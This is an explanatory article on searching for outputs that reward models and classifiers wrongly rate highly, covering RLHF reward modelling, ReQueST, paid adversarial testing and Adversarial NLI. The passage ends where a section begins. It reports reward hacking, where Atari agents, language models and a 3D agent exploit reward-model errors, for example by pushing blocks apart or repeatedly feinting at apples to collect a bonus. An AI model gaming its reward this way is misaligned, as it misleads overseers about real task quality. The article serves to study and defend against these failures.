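# Testing a learned system on outputs it wrongly rates highly

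## Why a learned system is tested on outputs it wrongly rates highly

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a stretch of a robot's movement, by predicting how much people would like it. Developers fit it to a record of human judgements, then use its scores to train the model that produces the outputs. Reward models are one type of learned system, meaning a trained model that scores or classifies items. A learned system's overseer is the person or process whose preference it should predict.

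A learned system's average error rate describes its mistakes well enough for many purposes, but not when a program searches for whatever the system scores highest. The search ends among the highest-scoring outputs, where the error rate may be very different from the rate elsewhere. Researchers therefore deliberately look for outputs that the system scores highly but the overseer would reject. They turn these outputs into tests, often add them to the training data, and search again after retraining.

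### Fitting a score to human choices

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. For a task like cleaning a table, nobody can easily write the reward as a formula, and a person can't rate every attempt because training may take thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead fitted a reward function to a modest number of human choices. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip in each pair. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In some tasks, comparisons suited the contractors better than numerical scores, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, adds that pairwise comparison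 copes with the inconsistency of absolute ratings.

To get from choices to scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers one output to another depend on the difference between their scores, much as the difference between two Elo ratings predicts who will win a game of chess. For answers to a written prompt it reads:

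$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, fits the parameters by minimising a loss built from this probability:

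$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of human comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the team averaged over all the pairs in each ranking. The loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points above the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points below. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers the scores of the others.

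The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. A "high" score can therefore only mean high relative to other outputs. The loss also does not directly constrain the scores of outputs unlike any in $D$, so those scores are extrapolations.

On ordinary pairs of outputs, a reward model can predict human choices almost as well as people agree with one another. The reward models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose judgements were used to train them, and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. These figures are averages, so they do not show which outputs the models misjudge.

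Researchers call the model that produces the outputs the policy. In training, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

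Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. This objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out its weakness, which is that the score is in an exponent, so an overestimate multiplies an output's probability. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a bad output that scores 1.5 points too high becomes about 20 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored outputs.

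Developers can also search for high-scoring outputs without any training. In best-of-$n$ selection, a program draws $n$ outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

### High score, rejected output

If the developer sets a cut-off for high scores and the overseer accepts or rejects each output, four combinations are possible.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
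| **High score** | Correct. The search delivers a good output. | Confident error. The search delivers a bad output. |
| **Low score** | Missed good output. The search passes over it and may find another. | Correct. The search passes over a bad output. |

A confident error is an item that the learned system scores highly but the overseer does not prefer. "Confident" refers to how high the score is. This is different from uncertainty, which Christiano and colleagues used to choose their questions, because several reward models can agree closely on a score and all be wrong.

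An invented example shows how misleading the overall error rate can be. A policy produces 1,000 candidate outputs for one prompt, and a reward model scores them. It gives the top score to 20 good outputs and 5 bad ones, and low scores to the other 975, which are all bad. The reward model's overall error rate is therefore 0.5%, and a tester who checks 100 outputs at random has a 59% chance of finding no errors. But the 5 errors make up 20% of the 25 outputs with the top score, so a tester who checks only those 25 will find every error.

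Now suppose the five errors are instead low scores for 5 of the 20 good outputs, and no bad output gets a high score. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, but every top-scored output is good.

Agrawal and colleagues proved a general version of this for best-of-$n$ selection with a reward model that simply passes or fails each output. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are good and $\alpha$ the share of bad outputs that pass. If all good outputs pass, the chance that the selected output is good approaches

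$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as $n$ grows. In the example $p$ is 0.02 and $\alpha$ is 5/980, which gives 80%, and no amount of further sampling raises it. Failing some of the good outputs, with no bad ones passing, costs only extra samples. An older experiment, *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), found a similar asymmetry in reinforcement learning by flipping rewards at random. Undeserved rewards damaged learning much more than missing ones did, since an agent that misses some rewards can still collect others and learn, if more slowly.

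A reward model that let through only five bad outputs in 980 would be very good by current standards. Agrawal and colleagues studied process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps on a benchmark but rejected only 31% of incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a common training set, 73% of the labelled steps are correct although only 14% of the full solutions are, so a model trained on single steps learns mostly from correct examples.

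Misranking the outputs near the top does damage even when none of them is terrible. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes what happens to a policy when its reward model reverses the order of the best outputs and ranks everything else correctly. The policy looks acceptable near its starting point, but its win rate collapses as it moves away. A reward model that ranked just the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest brought the policy close to the best achievable result at moderate distances from the starting point. The calculations rest on simplifying assumptions about how quality is distributed, but they agree with the pass-or-fail theorem about where accuracy matters.

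### When the policy finds the errors by itself

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors rather than by producing better outputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprints a plot of this from earlier Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time, the reward model's score rose while the actual game score plummeted. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with language models in 2023. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes their measure, which is the gap between the score from the reward model being optimised and the score from a separate reference model.

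*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes the divergence between score and quality to a shift in the policy's outputs during training. Early on, high scores and real quality go together. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

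Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, wrong scores for outputs the policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. Errors on outputs that score below the policy's average are also mostly harmless. Some even help, because a low score for a mediocre output can keep the policy from settling on it. However, a middling score for a bad output can stall training if the policy already produces that output often, so testing only the highest-rated outputs could miss harmful errors.

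But rarity gives only limited protection. In the proof by Shang and colleagues, the guarantee holds only for outputs rarer than a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as training runs longer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a generator produces three outputs with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. The overseer's acceptance of them is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so an ordinary check finds nothing wrong. But the rare output is the worst of the three and has the highest reward. Under the formula for the optimal policy, it makes up about 23% of what the policy produces when the penalty's strength, $\beta$, is 0.01, and about 86% when $\beta$ is 0.004.

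Best-of-$n$ selection can hide the problem in a similar way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers wrong answers that score lower than correct ones on average but whose scores vary more. Sampling more answers first helps and later hurts, because the largest scores in a big sample come increasingly from the more variable group. When both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the turn comes at roughly

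$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ the spreads. If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, $n^*$ is about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000, and a developer who checks quality at 16 samples will probably see only improvement.

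So the case for looking for confident errors is strong where optimisation is strong, and weaker for outputs that no plausible policy would reach. But this does not mean anyone can yet predict from a reward model's test results how well a policy trained on it will do. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and measured how the language models' gains correlated with the reward models' ranking accuracy, the standard measure. Excluding harmless errors usually improved the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4 and in some settings was negative. They simulated the true preferences with another reward model, which is a further reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

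### The proposals of 2016 and 2018

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests searching for these errors deliberately. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using up cleaning supplies, which normally goes with cleaning, it might pour bleach down the drain. The second case illustrates Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper argues that a potentially powerful learner has an advantage because it looks for weaknesses in a reward function that does not respond. It suggests making the reward function an agent too, so that it can explore its surroundings and look for situations that the learner rates highly but a person would not.

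The proposal requires the checking agent to be more powerful than the agent it checks "in a somewhat subtle sense", but doesn't explain that sense. The reason for the requirement is still fairly clear. If the checker searches less well than the policy, it may find no wrongly high-rated outputs while the policy finds many.

Two years later Leike and colleagues proposed a workflow based on this idea. Agents are trained to find weaknesses in the reward model, and the user reviews the failures they find and adds them to the feedback data. Leike and colleagues compared these agents to red teams, the groups that organisations set up to attack their own defences. They also proposed collecting feedback while the policy trains, but that corrects a loophole only after the policy has started to use it. Even if training agents to find failures worked, they wrote, it might push the need for data "beyond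 affordable limits". Both papers set out research agendas and left open whether such a search works.

### What a probe needs

A probe is a set of test cases made by searching for a system's confident errors. Making one requires a generator of candidate cases (a person, an optimiser or a language model), the system's own score for each candidate, and a source of verdicts on whether those scores are deserved. The verdicts are needed because a high score alone doesn't show that an output is an error. In the invented example, 20 of the 25 top-scored outputs deserved their high scores. Sampling 1,000 outputs from the policy was enough to find the errors in that example. If confident errors occurred once in ten million outputs, sampling would rarely find one, and the generator would have to target them.

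The errors a test can find depend largely on who or what generates the cases. A person tends to try inputs that would occur to people, while an optimiser searches for any input that raises the score, including inputs that no policy would ever produce, so testers have to check separately whether the inputs are realistic. Leike and colleagues noted that an agent in an environment cannot feed the reward model any input it likes and has to bring the input about through its actions. A failure on gibberish, however striking, may therefore matter less than an ordinary failure on a plausible answer.

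The verdicts are usually the expensive part of the test. To save money, many researchers use a model or rule to label the cases instead of a person, but the test is then only as reliable as that stand-in. Human verdicts can also miss errors, because a person who makes the same mistake as the system will accept its wrong score as correct.

Developers can add the errors they found to the training data and retrain, which completes one round of the process. Retraining also changes the scores of other outputs. The five bad outputs in the example may fall to the bottom of the list while five different ones rise to the top, and rerunning the old test cases would not reveal the new ones. Finding them takes another search and another set of verdicts, which incurs the cost that worried Leike and colleagues.

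## Imagined behaviour shown to the user before an agent is deployed

A reinforcement learning agent usually discovers that a state is dangerous by entering it, so a robot has to drive into a ditch before anyone can mark the ditch as bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoided this by having the user judge imagined behaviour. In their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), an optimiser generates short stretches of behaviour and the user labels them. The reward model trains on these labels before any agent acts on its scores. Some of the generated behaviour is whatever the current reward model scores highest, which makes ReQueST an early working version of the search that Leike and colleagues proposed the year before.

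### How the method makes a query

ReQueST needs a record of past behaviour to start from. Random movement or safe demonstrations by an expert will do, according to DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), a summary for general readers. The record serves to train a model that generates plausible starting states and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. Together they form a learned simulator. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written $\tau$, and the simulator gives it the probability

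$$p_\phi(\tau) = p_\phi(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $T$ the number of steps and $\phi$ the simulator's parameters. A trajectory in which a car jumps sideways between two frames has a very low probability.

To make a query, the optimiser looks for the trajectory

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

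Here $J(\tau)$ is the query objective, a number that is high for trajectories worth asking about. The other term rewards realism, and $\lambda \geq 0$ sets its weight. The optimiser repeatedly calculates how small changes to the trajectory would alter the total and makes the changes that raise it.

Suppose trajectory A has an objective value of 10 and a log-probability of −40, while trajectory B has 6 and −8. With $\lambda$ at 0, the search picks A. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, A's total falls to 2 and B's to 4.4, so the search picks B. The totals are equal when $\lambda$ is 0.125. Raising $\lambda$ makes the queries more realistic but may keep the search from reaching the unusual situations in which the reward model is wrong. If $\lambda$ is too low, the search may produce queries that make no sense to the user or that the agent would never meet.

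The user labels every step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and a neural network learns to predict the labels. The search then runs again on the retrained model. Once the user is satisfied, the agent starts to act with model predictive control. It simulates many sequences of actions, carries out the first steps of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

### The four query objectives

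Reddy and colleagues ran the search with four objectives. DeepMind published videos of the resulting queries in Car Racing, a video game in which the agent should cover as much road as possible and keep off the grass.

| What the search maximises | What the user's label can do | Query in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, measured by how far several reward models disagree | Settle a point on which the models differ | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
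| Predicted reward | Correct a score that is too high | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Predicted reward with the sign reversed | Confirm an unsafe state or correct a score that is too low | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Novelty, meaning distance from the trajectories already labelled | Fill a gap in the training data | The car stands still |

The videos come from a fully trained reward model, so the query with the highest predicted reward shows ordinary good driving. Earlier in training, a search for the highest predicted reward may find something the user dislikes.

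Only the reward-maximising objective directly targets confident errors, which have high scores by definition. The search for low scores instead finds unsafe states or good behaviour that the model undervalues. The search for novelty does not use the scores, so it can find confident errors only by chance.

Systems more commonly choose what to ask based on uncertainty. *PRIMT* (2025), for example, describes a system that learns rewards from preferences and asks about the pairs of trajectories for which predictions vary most across an ensemble of models. But this kind of search misses errors that all the models share. If three reward models score one trajectory 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and another −0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, the search asks about the second. The user may dislike the first just as much, but its high score would go uncorrected. Models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake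 in a region that the data do not cover.

Choosing queries by uncertainty has an advantage when labels are expensive, because if the models disagree, any label will contradict at least one of them. A query chosen to maximise predicted reward provides little new information if the predicted reward was accurate.

### The corner beyond the goal

The clearest example of a correction comes from a two-dimensional navigation task. An agent moves around a square and has to reach a goal region without entering a trap. In training it starts in the lower left corner, at (0, 0). In the test it starts in the upper right corner, at (1, 1), and has to get around the trap to reach the goal.

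From the lower left, moving up and to the right brings the agent closer to the goal. A reward model trained on few labels learns this pattern and extends it too far, so it also gives high scores to positions above and to the right of the goal. No labelled example contradicts those scores. The reward-maximising search then produces queries in the upper right corner, where it finds the highest score. The user labels them neutral, and after retraining the corner loses its high score. Without that correction, an agent that began the test in the corner would probably have stayed there.

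The baselines, which Reddy and colleagues adapted from earlier work, gathered their data by running an agent in the training environment. The agent soon found the goal and stopped exploring, so the user never got to label the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected all the unsafe states, and DeepMind reports that the ReQueST agent never crashed and succeeded significantly more often than the baseline agents.

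This result depended on the change of starting corner. When the test and training environments were the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and in some cases did worse. This is probably because an agent starting from a familiar place rarely visits the regions where the extra queries improve the reward model. Shang and colleagues' proof about rare outputs is consistent with this explanation.

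Reddy and colleagues also tested removing each query type in turn, and dropping the reward-maximising queries did not hurt performance in the navigation task. The square is small, and queries chosen for novelty or uncertainty could well have reached the same corner. So the example shows that a search for high scores can find a confident error, but not that the other queries would have missed it. According to DeepMind, how useful each query type was depended on the task and the amount of training data.

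The navigation task also avoided the conflict between realistic and informative queries. Reddy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 there and made each query a single step, which caused no problems because every position in the square makes sense. In Car Racing, unrealistic queries were hard to interpret, and the best value of $\lambda$ differed between the two tasks.

The experiments could not measure how much of a problem confusing queries would be in practice, because a program stood in for the user and labelled every query. Unlike a person, the program labels any image, however strange, without getting tired or guessing.

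### The test with human labellers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the program with paid contractors and moved to a three-dimensional world that the agent sees in the first person. The agent should eat three apples, two in the open and one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the floor. In the other, the distance between two red blocks sets the agent's reward, so bumping into a block can corrupt the reward. Each version came in three sizes, and the smaller ones left less room for error.

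Most of the human effort went into the simulator. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the world as safely as they could, which produced 15,000 trajectories and about 10 million frames. The reward model needed only ten more hours of human effort. For each 50-frame clip, a contractor drew a curve that rated every moment on a scale from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips showed random actions. Rahtz and colleagues trained a reward model on those curves, then used gradient search to synthesise another 200 clips, half to maximise predicted reward and half to minimise it. They did not use the uncertainty and novelty queries.

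In the version with an edge, training a ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than training an agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All of the unsafe acts in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. An agent moving at random ate one apple and fell off the edge in about half of its episodes. In the version with blocks, the standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value. Only the ReQueST agents could do the task.

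This was good evidence that people could supply the data, but much weaker evidence about confident errors. To see how much data the reward model needed, Rahtz and colleagues trained it on different fractions of the curves, and the agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 of them. But those fractions mixed random clips with optimised ones, so the test doesn't show what the 100 reward-maximising clips contributed.

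The simulator's picture quality limited how accurate the labels could be. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to draw a zero whenever they couldn't tell what was happening. That label helps if the reward model had given the blurred footage a high score, but it is wrong if the blur hid a fall.

The finished agent still used one exploit. The contractors' curves rated how close the agent was to an apple, so an agent could have scored well by standing next to one without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it would when the agent ate the apple. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, and it could do this repeatedly. The gradient search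 for queries had maximised only the learned score, without the bonus, so it wasn't testing the quantity that the agent later optimised.

Rahtz and colleagues also had trouble judging when a reward model was ready. Its error on held-back curves predicted the agent's performance poorly, partly because the labelled clips did not represent the states the agent would visit. In the end they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the environment that stood in for the real world. The method was meant to avoid this step, which nobody could do safely with a real robot.

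### Cheaper queries

Two later projects kept the learned simulator but changed how they generate queries. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, objected that ReQueST asks users to label every state. Their users instead compare two whole trajectories from the agent's own planning. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, samples new ones near them, and repeats. The system saves trajectories from every stage, so the queries need no separate search. The later trajectories approach what the reward model currently rates highest, so the user can correct a wrong score early.

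The system asks the user to compare the pairs from this pool whose answers should be most informative about the true reward, which favours pairs on which plausible reward models disagree. If all the models wrongly prefer the same trajectory, the comparison will seem uninformative and the user may never see it, even though planning has already produced a trajectory that would expose the error.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested ReQueST in Car Racing with real users. They argue that simulated feedback doesn't work here because the game's built-in reward applies to real game states, not imagined ones. Synthesising one 50-step query took 3 minutes and 14 seconds. The ReQueST model with the best combination of driving and safety needed 75 such queries, so the user had to wait about four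 hours in total.

As an alternative, Kazantzidis and colleagues had the user play the game inside the learned simulator for five minutes and took the queries from that play. The played segments scored 25.64 on a measure of diversity, compared with 14.38 for ReQueST's. The resulting agents earned a higher average return at every number of labels tested, although the difference between the best models over ten trials was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.06). The cars spent about the same amount of time on the grass under both methods.

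Playing clearly takes fewer resources than searching for confident errors, but it cannot replace that search. The user plays before there is a reward model, so the played segments can't target that model's mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest starting with played segments, then using one or a few rounds of optimised queries to cover the regions that the player missed.

### When the imagined video is wrong

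A user's label can correct the reward model but not the simulator. If a video shows a robot lifting a cup that it would drop in reality, the user will correctly label the video as good. The robot's action will keep a score that is too high, and more labels of the same type will not fix the error.

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, looked for these cases using a reward model that scores imagined videos of robot actions. They collected 32,000 pairs, each with an imagined video and a record of the same actions carried out in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. A formula rated each execution for progress, correctness, handling, safety and stability. They then trained a second model, the auditor, to recognise overestimates. An action sequence counted as an overestimate if its predicted score was at least 0.58, its execution score was at most 0.42, and the gap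 was at least 0.20. These thresholds define a confident error numerically, with the formula standing in for the overseer.

The imagined videos lost a lot of information. A reward model that was given them picked the best of five candidates 33% of the time, compared with 51% for one trained on recordings of the actual executions. The auditor recovered only part of the loss. Kong and colleagues used the predicted scores to choose better training examples for a robot policy, and let the auditor veto choices it rated as risky. The policy's success rate reached 76.25%, 3 percentage points higher than with the original examples. The veto accounted for about half of the gain.

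Imagined video works well for comparing whole policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) ran robot policies in a video simulator, had a vision-language model judge the results, and obtained a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluations. Errors in individual videos can cancel out in a policy's average, but not when an optimiser picks the one video with the highest score. Jeon and Ye also name simulator errors as a source of unreliable results.

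Testers can check the video against reality when a risky scene can be staged safely. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes using Google's Veo video model to search for unsafe behaviour by robot policies. In one generated scene, a robot instructed to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. The researchers rebuilt such scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviour the model had predicted.

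## People paid to write examples that fool the current model

ReQueST's optimiser could generate only behaviour that its simulator could produce. For systems that classify text, researchers have instead paid people to search for examples that fool the system. People need no simulator, and they can draw on knowledge of language and the world that the system may lack. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described an early version, designed to help companies keep their advertisements off web pages with hateful or adult content.

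### Higher pay for confident mistakes

A hate speech classifier outputs the probability that a web page is hateful. Fewer than 1 page in 1,000 is hateful. If the classifier correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a tester sampling at random has to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passes as harmless. The tester will also see around 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flags. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the missed pages either, because advertisements appear on them as usual and usually nobody reports it.

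People commonly save effort by checking only the cases on which the classifier is least certain. Attenberg and colleagues call errors among these cases known unknowns, because the low confidence gives a warning. Unknown unknowns are cases on which the classifier is confident and wrong. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* illustrates the difference with a system that recognises cats in photos, where a person checks only the photos the system is unsure about. A classifier's score is a probability, so a high score for "harmless" on a hateful page is a confident error, and therefore an unknown unknown.

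Attenberg and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker earned 1 cent for every five web addresses submitted, plus a bonus for each page that the classifier got wrong. This bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, reaching a maximum of 50 cents when confidence was close to 100%. Workers also got a small bonus for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with little confidence. Separate, trusted judges decided the right answer for each page.

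The designers arrived at this rule after several attempts. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for the judges and couldn't tell whether they were doing well, so the designers began to show the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because those were easier to find. Some entered random addresses and claimed every time that the classifier was wrong. Splitting the work into two tasks solved much of this. In the task for finding offensive pages that the classifier missed, the system could instantly reject any page that the classifier clearly flagged.

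For comparison, student interns inspected a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's range of confidence. The classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages they checked for hate speech, compared with 27% of the pages from paid workers. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. Workers chose pages they expected to fool the classifier, so these percentages don't estimate its error rate on the web.

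The workers had also found blind spots, meaning kinds of input on which a system errs systematically. A new classifier trained on some of the errors they found could label the others fairly accurately, which would be unlikely if the errors were unrelated. The same classifier did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods found different problems. Attenberg and colleagues did not test whether the workers' finds could be used to fix the original classifier, and they warned that giving a model's largest mistakes too much weight in training can be catastrophic.

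### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) retrained the model on the examples the writers found, then paid writers to attack the new version. The task was natural language inference (NLI). The model reads a passage (the context) and a sentence (the hypothesis). It decides whether the hypothesis is definitely correct given the context (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

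A writer receives a context and a target label, such as contradiction, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label. The writer immediately sees the model's probabilities for the three labels. If the model gets the label right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. If the model gets it wrong, the writer explains what might have misled it, and two other people check the label. A third person breaks ties, and the researchers discard pairs that remain in dispute. Writers earn a bonus for errors that the checkers confirm.

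One context from the second round describes melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer had to give a hypothesis that contradicted the context, and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment, perhaps because most of the hypothesis repeats words from the context. One checker chose contradiction, another chose neutral, and the third chose contradiction.

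After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on all the data so far. The training data included attempts that had failed to fool the model, but the test sets contained only examples confirmed to have fooled it. The writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a stronger language model, in the other two. For RoBERTa, the system randomly picked one of several trained copies at each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

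| Round | Model under attack | Source of contexts | Training examples | Test examples | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, with data from round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with data from rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts and others | 100,459 | 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

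The confirmed error rate fell by more than half between the first two rounds, but retraining doesn't explain the whole drop because the underlying model changed too. On the Wikipedia contexts in rounds 2 and 3, which allow a better comparison, the rate fell much less, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

The share of apparent errors that checkers confirmed also fell, from about 62% in the first round to about 49% in the other two. As the model improved, a disagreement between the model and the writer became more likely to be the writer's mistake or an ambiguous case. Without this checking, a tester would have counted roughly twice as many errors in the later two rounds as checkers confirmed.

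Retraining helped most with the errors that writers had already found. Adding the second round's data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the second test from 19.3% to 44.3%, but the new model scored only 20.4% on the third test, where guessing would give 33%. That score was low partly because the third test consists of items that fooled copies of that model. BERT's scores are a less circular check, since nobody wrote the third round's items to fool it. Training on data from the first two rounds raised BERT's score on the third test only from 28.8% to 33.4%, while adding the third round's data raised it to 46.1%.

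The models may have learned less about inference than even these gains suggest. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second test and 44.4% on the third. A version that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from its context requires reading the context, so the models may have learned mostly from how writers phrased their hypotheses. Nie and colleagues argue that the tests were very hard, and that the data did teach the task, because a model trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored about 86% on MNLI, an ordinary NLI test. Both explanations could be partly right.

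All of these scores are from 2019. They are useful evidence about the method, but much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models get wrong.

### From separate rounds to a standing platform

Nie and colleagues suggested that the rounds could continue indefinitely. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built a website for running such rounds. A visitor picks a task, writes an example that might fool the current model, and sees the model's answer and which words most influenced it. Other people check the examples that succeed. The research teams that run the tasks then use these examples to test existing models and train new ones, which become the next targets. A model's error rate on these attempts also serves as a measure of its quality.

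Dynabench started with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In sentiment analysis, people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than people who wrote from scratch. Hate speech depends so much on context that the team working on it hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. Over four rounds, the analysts tried to fool a model initially trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements, and the team retrained it after each round.

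*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) later let developers upload models for Dynabench to run in the cloud, so that users could try to fool them directly. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for creating new tasks. Dynabench then moved from Facebook to MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. By then it had more than 1,800 registered users, who had contributed over 500,000 examples.

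The move also broadened the platform's purpose, as MLCommons planned to use it for DataPerf, a competition about the quality of training data. In late 2024, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* still described its work as powered by Dynabench, but its goals included DataPerf and improving Common Crawl, an archive of web text. Fooling the current model was no longer the main activity. The original game has had at least one recent revival. *Beat the Machine* (Kota Raju, 2025) again used it to look for systematic errors in predictive models, but this is a conference paper by a single independent researcher, so it isn't evidence of wide use.

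### What twenty rounds achieved

Three rounds are too few to show whether the gains continue. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran twenty rounds, about one a day. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages from old books and reduced the labels to two, entailed or not entailed.

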